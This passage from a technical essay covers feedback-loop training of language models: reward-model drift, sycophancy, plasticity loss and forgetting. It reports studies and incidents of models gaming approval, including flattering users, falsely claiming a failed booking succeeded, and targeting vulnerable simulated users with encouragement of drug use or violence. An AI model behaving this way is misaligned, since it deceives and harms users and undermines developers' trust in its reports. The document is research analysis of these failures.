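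The judge in the experiment never changed, which favoured pooling because a comparison from the first round was still correct in the fourth. Real users' preferences drift, so their old comparisons can become misleading. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 votes per round to track the share of users who prefer one style of answer, currently about 70%. After four rounds, pooling all the votes gives a smaller expected squared error than using only the newest batch if the share moves steadily by less than about 0.8 percentage points per round. After 20 rounds, that limit falls to about 0.15 points.

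### The missing term in the policy's gradient

A faster reward model can prevent the growing swings in the two-parameter example. However, Gauthier and colleagues show that the policy can move towards worse answers even if the reward model is fully retrained after every policy update.

Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty, and let φ*(θ) be the reward model that results from retraining on the policy's answers. After retraining, the policy's objective is J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, its gradient is

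∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

Standard methods compute only the first term, as if the reward model would never change. The second term, the steering term, measures how the policy's answers affect its future scores through retraining. Leaving it out can lead to a failure that Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse.

A one-parameter reward model is enough to produce this failure. Let y be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose its value to users is

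U(y) = 4y − y²,

which is highest at 200 words. The reward model can only give scores of the form φy. When it is retrained on answers of the current length, it fits their value exactly, so φ* = 4 − y. Ignoring the KL penalty, the ordinary gradient is φ* and the steering term is y × dφ*/dy = −y.

| Answer length | Value to users | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
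| 100 words | 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 200 words | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 300 words | 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 400 words | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

A policy that starts at 100 words and follows the ordinary gradient passes the best length and continues to 400 words, where its answers have no value to users. After each retraining, the reward model scores the policy's current answers exactly right but wrongly predicts that longer answers would be better. With the full gradient, the policy stops at 200 words.

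In a real loop, the reward model's lag behind the policy can add to the problem. Gauthier and colleagues describe how a policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. By the time retraining has corrected the scores for those answers, the policy has moved on to others that the reward model has not yet been trained to score accurately.

Including the steering term does not necessarily improve a policy, because the full term also favours answers that would raise the policy's future scores by making the reward model overrate them. The practical version avoids part of this problem because it includes only the effect that training on an answer has on that answer's own score. With accurate labels, such training lowers the score of an overrated answer and raises that of an underrated one.

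For a reward model trained with squared error, the practical correction to an answer's score r is

−γ (r − U) ‖∇r‖²,

where U is the answer's true value and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose answer A has a score of 5 but a true value of 2, answer B has a score of 4 and a true value of 4.5, and ‖∇r‖² is 1 for both. With γ = 0.5, the corrected scores are 3.5 for A and 4.25 for B, so the policy now learns from B instead of A.

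Developers don't know U, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that compares the reward model before and after its latest update. If the update lowered an answer's score, the method treats the answer as overrated and lowers its score further. For reward models trained on comparisons, the method applies the same rule to changes in the score difference between two answers.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that each policy has exactly one best reward model. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption in a small neural network and found negative curvature in at least one direction at each of the 81 points they tested. At most of these points, the simplified correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the more exact formula. But the more exact formula also depends on the failed assumption, so this agreement does not show that either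 version predicts what retraining will do.

### Tests of the correction

In a simulation with a known value function, Gauthier and colleagues trained a policy for 4,000 rounds against a reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. Under ordinary training, the policy moved towards the best answer and then drifted away from it. With the correction, the policy ended close to the best answer. However, this version of the correction used the true value of each answer, while ordinary training used only the reward model's estimates.

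They also tested two versions on a language model with about a billion parameters. A frozen model of the same size acted as the oracle, whose preferences the reward model was meant to learn. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and the training program selected the answer with the highest score, with or without the correction. The policy then learned to imitate the selected answer, and the reward model trained on the oracle's comparison between that answer and a reference answer.

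Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Correction | Wins against ordinary training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the oracle's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Using changes in the reward model | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The first comparison favours the correction, because the selection used the oracle's preferences about all eight answers, while ordinary training used its preference about only the selected answer. The second is a fairer test of the method, and the method's advantage there is small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided). All the training runs used the same random seed, so the p-value accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs.

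The experiment also differed from the theory because the reward model was not trained close to convergence between policy updates. The reward model and the policy took the same number of gradient steps, with learning rates in a ratio of only 2.5 to 1. However, only the reward model's final layer was trained, which makes its loss convex. Gauthier and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge its limited scale.

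### How the two studies fit together

Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation declined over successive rounds, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it could grow. Their setups differed in how much old data the reward model kept. In Gauthier and colleagues' main simulation, the reward model trained on the latest 50 examples, five of them new each round, so new data always made up 10% of the total. This is similar to using a constant step size. Raising the limit to 500 examples did not reliably prevent collapse. When the reward model kept all the old examples, the share of new data shrank like 1/k, where k is the round number, and ordinary training came close to the best answer.

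Larger reward models worked better in both studies. Wolf and colleagues got better results with 160 million parameters than with 70 million. In the simulation, increasing the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, even with only 50 stored examples.

The answer-length example suggests why capacity and old data can work together. A reward model with two parameters and scores φ₁y + φ₂y² could represent the users' values exactly. But if all its data come from answers of one length, many parameter values fit equally well, and some still give longer answers higher scores. Data from a second length are enough to determine both parameters, and the policy then settles at 200 words. The one-parameter reward model and its policy can settle only at 400 words, even with all the old data.

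Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy in every round, while Gauthier and colleagues continued training the same policy. When Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing with the same policy, it could not recover from its early mistakes, even though their reward model trained on a sample from every round. Restarting the policy might therefore have prevented some of the collapse that Gauthier and colleagues observed, but neither study tested this directly.

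Because both studies used fixed judges, neither measured the harm from keeping comparisons that no longer match users' preferences. A developer could reduce this harm by asking current users to compare the old answers again. The reward model would still learn from a wide range of answers, but with up-to-date labels.

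## Does convergence mean that the reward model is right?

Convergence means only that the average correction has reached zero on the feedback the developer receives. The reward model can still be wrong. Training can converge to misleading scores if users reward the wrong answers or disagree with one another, or if no available reward model fits all their judgements.

### A bias that does not average out

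A constant bias b in the corrections can, as calculated earlier, move the limit by up to ‖b‖/m, where m is the curvature of the loss. If the mean field is a straight line, the shift is exactly b/m, because the biased mean field is

h(θ) = −m(θ − θ∗) + b,

which is zero at θ∗ + b/m. The step size does not appear in this expression, so smaller steps cannot correct the shift.

Averaging more votes reduces zero-mean noise but not bias. Suppose that 70% of users prefer answer A, but a badly placed button causes accidental taps that raise A's share of the recorded votes to 75%. The bias is 0.05 however many votes are collected. The typical noise in an average of n votes is about 0.43/√n, which is about 0.05 after 75 votes and 0.0004 after a million.

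For a Bradley–Terry score difference, the curvature is p(1 − p), or 0.21 at p = 0.7, so the formula gives a shift of 0.05/0.21 ≈ 0.24, close to the exact value of 0.25. The same bias shifts the score difference more where users nearly agree. Raising the recorded share from 94% to 99% increases the difference by 1.8.

Training generally reaches the true root only if the bias fades along the way. *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation* (Karandikar and Vidyasagar, 2024) discusses a classical condition for this convergence, which requires the biases, each multiplied by its step size, to have a finite sum. With step sizes of 1/n, a bias that shrinks like 1/√n satisfies the condition, but a constant bias does not.

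### Two groups, one score

Even when the votes are accurate, the score difference to which a reward model converges doesn't show whether the raters fall into groups with different preferences. Suppose that 70% of raters always prefer answer A, which is brief, and 30% always prefer answer B, which is detailed. The mean field for the score difference d is 0.7 − σ(d), so d converges to about 0.85, as in the first Bradley–Terry example. It converges to the same value if all raters belong to one group and each chooses A 70% of the time because they find the answers almost equally good.

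The policy may then almost never write the answer that the minority prefers. If the reference model is equally likely to write A or B and the KL weight is 0.1, the ideal policy writes B about once in 4,800 answers. With a KL weight of 1, it would write B 30% of the time.

With three answers, averaging can even reverse a majority's preference. Suppose that 55% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts B above A by 0.53 and predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, although 55% prefer A. This happens because each answer has a single score for both of its comparisons, and B always beats C, while A loses to C 45% of the time. If raters compare only A and B, the fit puts A above B by 0.20.

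*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) tested what this averaging does to an empathetic chatbot. The researchers trained it on the satisfaction of a mixed population without telling it which type of user it was talking to. The chatbot became more likely to endorse everyone's conduct, although it could still tell which users were at fault.

### When no reward model fits everywhere

In the three-answer example, no set of scores reproduces all the preferences, so the model is misspecified. Training finds the scores that best fit the comparisons in its data, and a different sample of outputs can lead to different scores.

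The earlier answer-length example shows the same effect. Answers of 100 and 300 words are both worth 3 to users, but the reward model can only give scores of the form φy, where y is the length in hundreds of words. If 90% of the sampled answers have 100 words and 10% have 300, the least-squares fit is φ = 2.0. If the shares are reversed, φ is about 1.02. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would not bring the two values together.

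*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies this argument to ordinary RLHF, where the policy's outputs move away from those the reward model learned from. After the first policy update, the reward model's parameters are generally no longer the best for the current policy, even with unlimited data.

Their remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each old example's loss by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the policy moves from 90% short answers to 90% long ones, the weights are 1/9 for short answers and 9 for long ones. Reweighting then gives φ ≈ 1.02 without any new labels. It also adds noise, since 100 reweighted answers are only about as informative as 12 fresh ones for estimating an average.

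The weight for a comparison is the product of the ratios for both answers, and it can be enormous for long texts. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which reduces a weight of a million to about 1.01 but restores some of the bias.

In most of these experiments, a reward model with 8 billion parameters replaced human judges. The table shows how often it rated the trained policy's answer above a reference answer.

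| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reward model retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and each of the others uses one. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 62.9% and then to 70.4%.

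Some of the gain came not from reweighting but from measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy rather than the original one. In a separate test with one seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Reweighting cannot correct biased labels, because it reuses them.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's social chatbots. Meta released the last eight to the public on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices on that month's batch of stored conversations, but only 56–58% on the next three batches. On conversations that annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50–51%, no better than guessing.

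A later reward model, trained on all the batches, predicted between 73% and 76% of the choices in each batch of stored conversations. Since one model could fit them all, the earlier one probably failed more because the data was unfamiliar than because it lacked capacity.

### How much do people reward agreement?

A well-studied bias in human feedback is a preference for sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how this preference enters a Bradley–Terry reward model. If the model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, it favours agreeing with a mistaken user when raters have positive average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one.

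The reward model can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing answer gets 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth. The average log-odds for agreement are about −0.09, so the reward model favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, and the effect grew with the number of candidates.

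One proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward model's score for answers that agree with a mistaken user. If all agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than all correcting ones, a penalty of 0.5 removes the advantage. However, the developer needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

The human data are less biased than these results might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three datasets for agreeableness. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected judgements in five countries.

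Ignoring ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena. A reward model whose only input was which answer was more agreeable would converge to scoring that answer about 0.36 higher. But agreeing with the user is often correct, and the more agreeable answer's lead was 14.2 points when users made valid factual claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, its lead was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

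The bias therefore depends on whom the developer asks and how. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. These results weaken the case against human preferences in general, but they do not measure the effect of repeatedly training on users' approval.

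### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes in how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

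Such changes can combine. Suppose the total reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.08, the KL weight is 0.02, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. The ideal policy then writes the candid answer 98% of the time. A change that lowers the candid answer's lead by 0.05 reduces this to 82%, and a second such change reduces it to 27%.

The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' positive feedback. That feedback included thumbs-up ratings, so the trial could have had the same bias as the new reward signal.

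The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

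In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised more choice of personality, because one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. More choice would help when two groups share one score. Long-term satisfaction may be a less biased target, but it still measures approval.

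### Training on users' approval

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live experiment at Meta that comes closer. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's messages would receive a Love Reaction (a heart). They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of this reward, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

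| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love Reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | none (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily optimised chatbot began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every turn. If these messages were still twice as likely to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 points of the 28% increase. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also observed.

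Nie and colleagues found a similar bias in thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give them at the end of conversations, where flattery was common, and often didn't give them to clarifying questions. The researchers concluded that models of these ratings were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, and used the models only to help select training examples.

Version 12 of their chatbot showed the danger of optimising too hard. A reward model trained on user traffic gave its answers a win rate of 70.7%, but one trained on internal traffic gave them only 43.7%. In a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team then capped such win rates at 65%, and later versions improved engagement again.

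More harmful behaviour has appeared in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded this. When only 2% of users rewarded such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with the others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

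Whether a model can identify the users who reward bad behaviour affects what it learns. The model in the experiment of Williams and colleagues could identify these users and targeted them, while the model in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* could not, and its behaviour changed for all users.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. A 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 4.9% gain in vote share in elections came with 22.3% more, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. The simulations show that an approval signal can reward disinformation, but they don't measure how often real users would reward it.

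### When users expose errors

Developers who train on live feedback reply that real users find errors that a fixed benchmark would miss. Nie and colleagues discovered from live traffic that their chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English. After they collected examples and corrected the reward model's bias towards English, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Over the 15 versions, unnecessary refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. OpenAI also noticed the problem with GPT-4o within days of its release, partly through user feedback.

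Han and colleagues offer another argument for learning from users. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, their reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love Reactions in live tests, so feedback from users can predict their reactions very well. But those versions had not been optimised for Love Reactions, and the correlation does not show that the answers that received more of them were more accurate or useful.

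The reply holds when users can recognise an error before they give feedback, and dislike it enough to change the average correction. Model output in the wrong language meets both conditions. In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, users asked for a booking but could not see that the booking tool had failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Suppose that an AI system fails to make a booking. If it claims that it succeeded, users rate it +1, or −1 if they have already discovered the lie. If it reports the failure honestly, its average rating is −0.4. When a share q of users discover the lie before rating, the average rating for lying is 1 − 2q, which is higher than the rating for honesty unless at least 70% of users discover the lie in time. Collecting feedback from more users would not change this if the same share discovered the lie.

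Flattery can fail the second condition, because users may see it and like it. The reward also did not penalize Composer's needless clarifying questions, although users could see them. A benchmark with known answers could detect the false booking even if the user was pleased, but it would miss the English replies to Hindi speakers unless its designers tested for them.

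## What does repeated fine-tuning do to a neural network?

Repeated fine-tuning can make a neural network slower to learn new tasks and worse at old ones. Researchers call the first problem loss of plasticity and the second catastrophic forgetting. The earlier results on tracking drifting preferences leave out both and assume that a correction of a given size closes the same share of the gap however long the system has been training. If a network's response to new data halves, its lag behind a steadily moving target doubles, even at the same learning rate.

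### How a network can lose plasticity

A linear reward model has fixed features, so it responds to new data as well after a million corrections as after ten. A deep network learns its features, and long training can damage them in at least three ways.

- **Inactive units.** A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is zero too, and no step size can revive it.
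- **Growing weights.** Many networks normalise the signals between layers, so doubling the weights before a normalisation step leaves the output unchanged. But it halves the gradient, and a step half as long turns a weight vector twice as long through only a quarter of the angle.
- **Falling rank.** If many units respond to the same things, the layer represents fewer distinct features. A reward model may then represent two different answers almost identically, which shrinks its corrections, as Xie and colleagues found.

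Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave the first large demonstration of the problem in modern networks. They paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to make a long sequence of tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the same network for 250 passes through 1,200 images and then tested it on 200 new ones. It scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network at every step size shown. The researchers reset the final layer for each task, so the damage was in the layers below it.

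A second experiment added image classes five at a time to the training set of an 18-layer network and restarted the learning-rate schedule after each addition. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. This advantage began to disappear after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of one trained from scratch.

The third experiment used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use in RLHF, to teach a simulated ant to walk. When the floor's friction stayed constant, the ant's data still changed with its behaviour. Even in this fixed environment, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed every attempt.

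### Do large language models lose plasticity?

Language models seem to lose plasticity too, but larger ones take much longer to do so. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per language each turn. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, measured how quickly the copy's loss fell, and discarded it.

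Training on other languages initially made Vietnamese easier to learn, except in the smallest models. Eventually, further training began to make it harder at every model size. This change came right after the first cycle for the models with 5 and 12 million parameters, and after the seventh for the 83-million-parameter model. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often obscured it.

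For a model with P parameters, the fitted onset is after

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

turns of 5 billion tokens. This gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 9 trillion for 7 billion. If the formula held for a trillion parameters, roughly the size of Cursor's Composer 2, the onset would come after about 540 trillion tokens. At 5 billion tokens per five-hour round, that would take about 60 years. But this extrapolates to models 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment, and from next-word prediction to reinforcement learning, where the ant's collapse was much faster.

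Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the problem doesn't require abrupt changes of task. No single proposed mechanism explained the results. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse after its fifth cycle without any increase in inactive units. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning deteriorated. A developer therefore can't rule out plasticity loss by monitoring one of these quantities, and would need to test how quickly a copy of the model learns something new.

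### Forgetting and the size of the steps

A system that tracks a moving target should forget old data, because they describe where the target used to be. Forgetting is harmful when the old skill is still useful, for example when an update that improves a chatbot's coding makes its German worse.

Suppose a training step of size a on a new task moves the parameters by −a g_new, where g_new is the gradient of the new task's loss. If g_old is the gradient of the old task's loss, which changes at most K times as fast as the parameters, then the old loss changes by at most

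−a(g_old · g_new) + ½Ka²‖g_new‖².

The first term lowers the old loss if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposing directions. The second term always raises the old loss, but it shrinks with the square of the step size.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds up these terms over a sequence of tasks, without assuming that the loss is convex. The resulting bound on forgetting depends on both sums in the Robbins–Monro conditions. The table gives these sums for the last nine of ten tasks, with 1,000 updates per task and a first step of size c.

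| Schedule | Sum of steps after the first task | Sum of squared steps after the first task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate c | 9,000c | 9,000c² |
| c/n, restarting with each task | 67c | 15c² |
| c/n, never restarting | 2.3c | 0.0009c² |

Continuous decay, in which the schedule never restarts, protects old tasks very well, but it leaves little step size for new ones. The first task gets a total step size of about 7.5c, and the nine later tasks together get less than a third of that. Zheng and colleagues tested all three types of schedule on ten image-classification tasks. Continuous decay kept forgetting close to zero but gave the lowest average accuracy. A network on a strict Robbins–Monro schedule may retain its first tasks mainly because it learns little afterwards.

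Smaller steps can also reduce forgetting even when the model learns the new task just as well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models with about a billion parameters each on conversations. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the original ones.

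When measured along a single step, the change in a network's representations grows roughly in proportion to the step, but the improvement in the loss does not. For example, take the loss θ²/2 and start at θ = 1. Moving θ by 0.1 toward the minimum lowers the loss by 0.095. Moving it by 1.5 overshoots the minimum and lowers the loss by only 0.375, which is about four times as much movement per unit of improvement. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that low learning rates reduce forgetting but need substantially more training steps.

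### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In several experiments, reinforcement learning damaged old skills less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Recent work suggests that careful tuning can remove much of the difference.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning new skills and keeping old ones. Reinforcement learning improved the new skills while scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached a similar level on the new skills only by losing old ones.

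Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the new and original models, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but slower learning of the new task. However, it argues that the KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting.

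Supervised training and reinforcement learning can move a model different distances from the original, as a question with two correct answers shows. Suppose the original model writes correct answer A with probability 40%, correct answer B with probability 10%, and wrong answers otherwise. Supervised training on examples that all use B teaches the model to always write B, which gives a KL divergence of 2.30 from the original, in the direction used for the RLHF penalty. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which at first include A four times as often as B, so it mostly reinforces A. Even if the model ended up always writing A, the divergence would be only 0.92. The smallest possible divergence for a model that is always right is 0.69, which occurs when A and B keep their original proportions.

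In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed supervised labels with this smallest divergence, and training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The source of the examples therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports this explanation for language models. Supervised training only on answers from the original model caused severe forgetting, but generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data could be enough to reduce it.

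Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that training on the model's own answers is necessary to limit forgetting. When they taught tool use to a 7-billion-parameter model by supervised fine-tuning, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on old ones. When they revisited the strongest case of forgetting in *Retaining by Doing* with different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss of old skills.

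Joshi and colleagues then compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, which also trains a model on its own answers. A copy of the model that can see an example answer serves as the teacher. For each method, they chose the settings with the best total of new and old scores.

| New task | Supervised: gain on new task | Supervised: loss on old tasks | Self-distillation: gain on new task | Self-distillation: loss on old tasks |
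|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods performed similarly on the first two tasks, but self-distillation did clearly better on the bar exam. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most 3 points on old tasks, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the exam, while supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. Training on the model's own answers is therefore not always necessary, but it makes the exact choice of settings matter less. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied their settings widely, so poor tuning may not explain the whole gap they found.

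Cursor's live training has this advantage because it is on-policy. Joshi and colleagues leave the tuning of reward models to future work.

### Schedules for a model that will train again

Developers often lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end of a training run, usually along a cosine curve. This reduces the noise in the finished model but leaves the rate too low for learning from new data, so they raise it again at the start of the next round, which is called re-warming. In a language-model experiment in *FIRE* (2026), for instance, the rate falls from 0.0006 to 0.00006 in the first phase and returns to 0.0006 early in the second. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that re-warming was necessary for the best adaptation to new data but could increase forgetting.

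One explanation is the curvature of the loss. In a direction with curvature H, a gradient step with learning rate a multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − aH. If H is above 2/a, each step overshoots and ends farther from the minimum. A high learning rate therefore keeps a model out of sharply curved regions, and lowering the rate lets it enter them. The limit on H is 20 when a = 0.1 and 200 when a = 0.01. If training at 0.01 reaches a curvature of 100, returning to 0.1 multiplies the displacement in that direction by −9 at the first step.

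Rofin and colleagues found signs of this in language models with published checkpoints from their original training. In the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, estimated curvature stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when it decayed. Checkpoints from the decay phase also forgot more during later fine-tuning. The evidence is correlational, and the simple limit of 2/a does not apply directly to the optimisers used for language models.

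*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained with different learning-rate schedules. Models that kept a constant rate ended pretraining with a higher loss than models whose rate had decayed. After fine-tuning, however, the constant-rate models scored higher than the best alternative, by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 8 billion. The decay that makes a model better for immediate release can therefore make it a worse starting point for the next round of training, a drawback that the classical theory does not include.

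"Infinite" schedules try to avoid this conflict by separating the model that keeps training from the model that users receive. The learning rate warms up once, falls to a moderate level and stays there. When a release is due, the developer saves a checkpoint and quickly lowers the rate on a copy. The next round continues from the saved checkpoint, so it needs no re-warming. *CoPeP* (2026), a benchmark for protein models, similarly decays the learning rate over the last 10,000 steps of each task and starts the next task from the checkpoint before the decay.

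Estimating a mean shows why this works. With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate is as noisy as a plain average of 19 measurements. If a copy of the estimate then takes steps of 1/20, 1/21 and so on for 100 measurements, it becomes as accurate as an average of 119, provided the mean stays fixed. The original keeps taking steps of 0.1, so it can still follow a change in the mean.

*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compared infinite schedules with repeated cosine decay in a 570-million-parameter language model. The model trained on 100 billion tokens of mostly English web text, then on 100 billion tokens of code. In some runs, half of the data in the second phase came from the first. The table gives average scores on seven tests of general language ability after the second phase.

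| Schedule | No old data | Half old data |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cosine | 38.58 | 46.37 |
| Infinite, constant rate 0.0001 | 40.09 | 46.39 |
| Infinite, constant rate 0.0002 | 39.31 | 46.81 |

Models trained with the infinite schedules forgot less, but including old data in the training reduced forgetting much more. Without old data, models trained at the lower constant rate kept their old skills best but learned code slightly less well than those trained with cosine decay. Models trained at the higher constant rate learned code about as well as with cosine decay. In an image experiment that used three datasets in turn and no old data, accuracy on the first dataset fell from about 60% to 33% with repeated cosine decay and to 36% with the infinite schedule. A good schedule therefore helps, but it does not prevent severe forgetting after a large change in the data.

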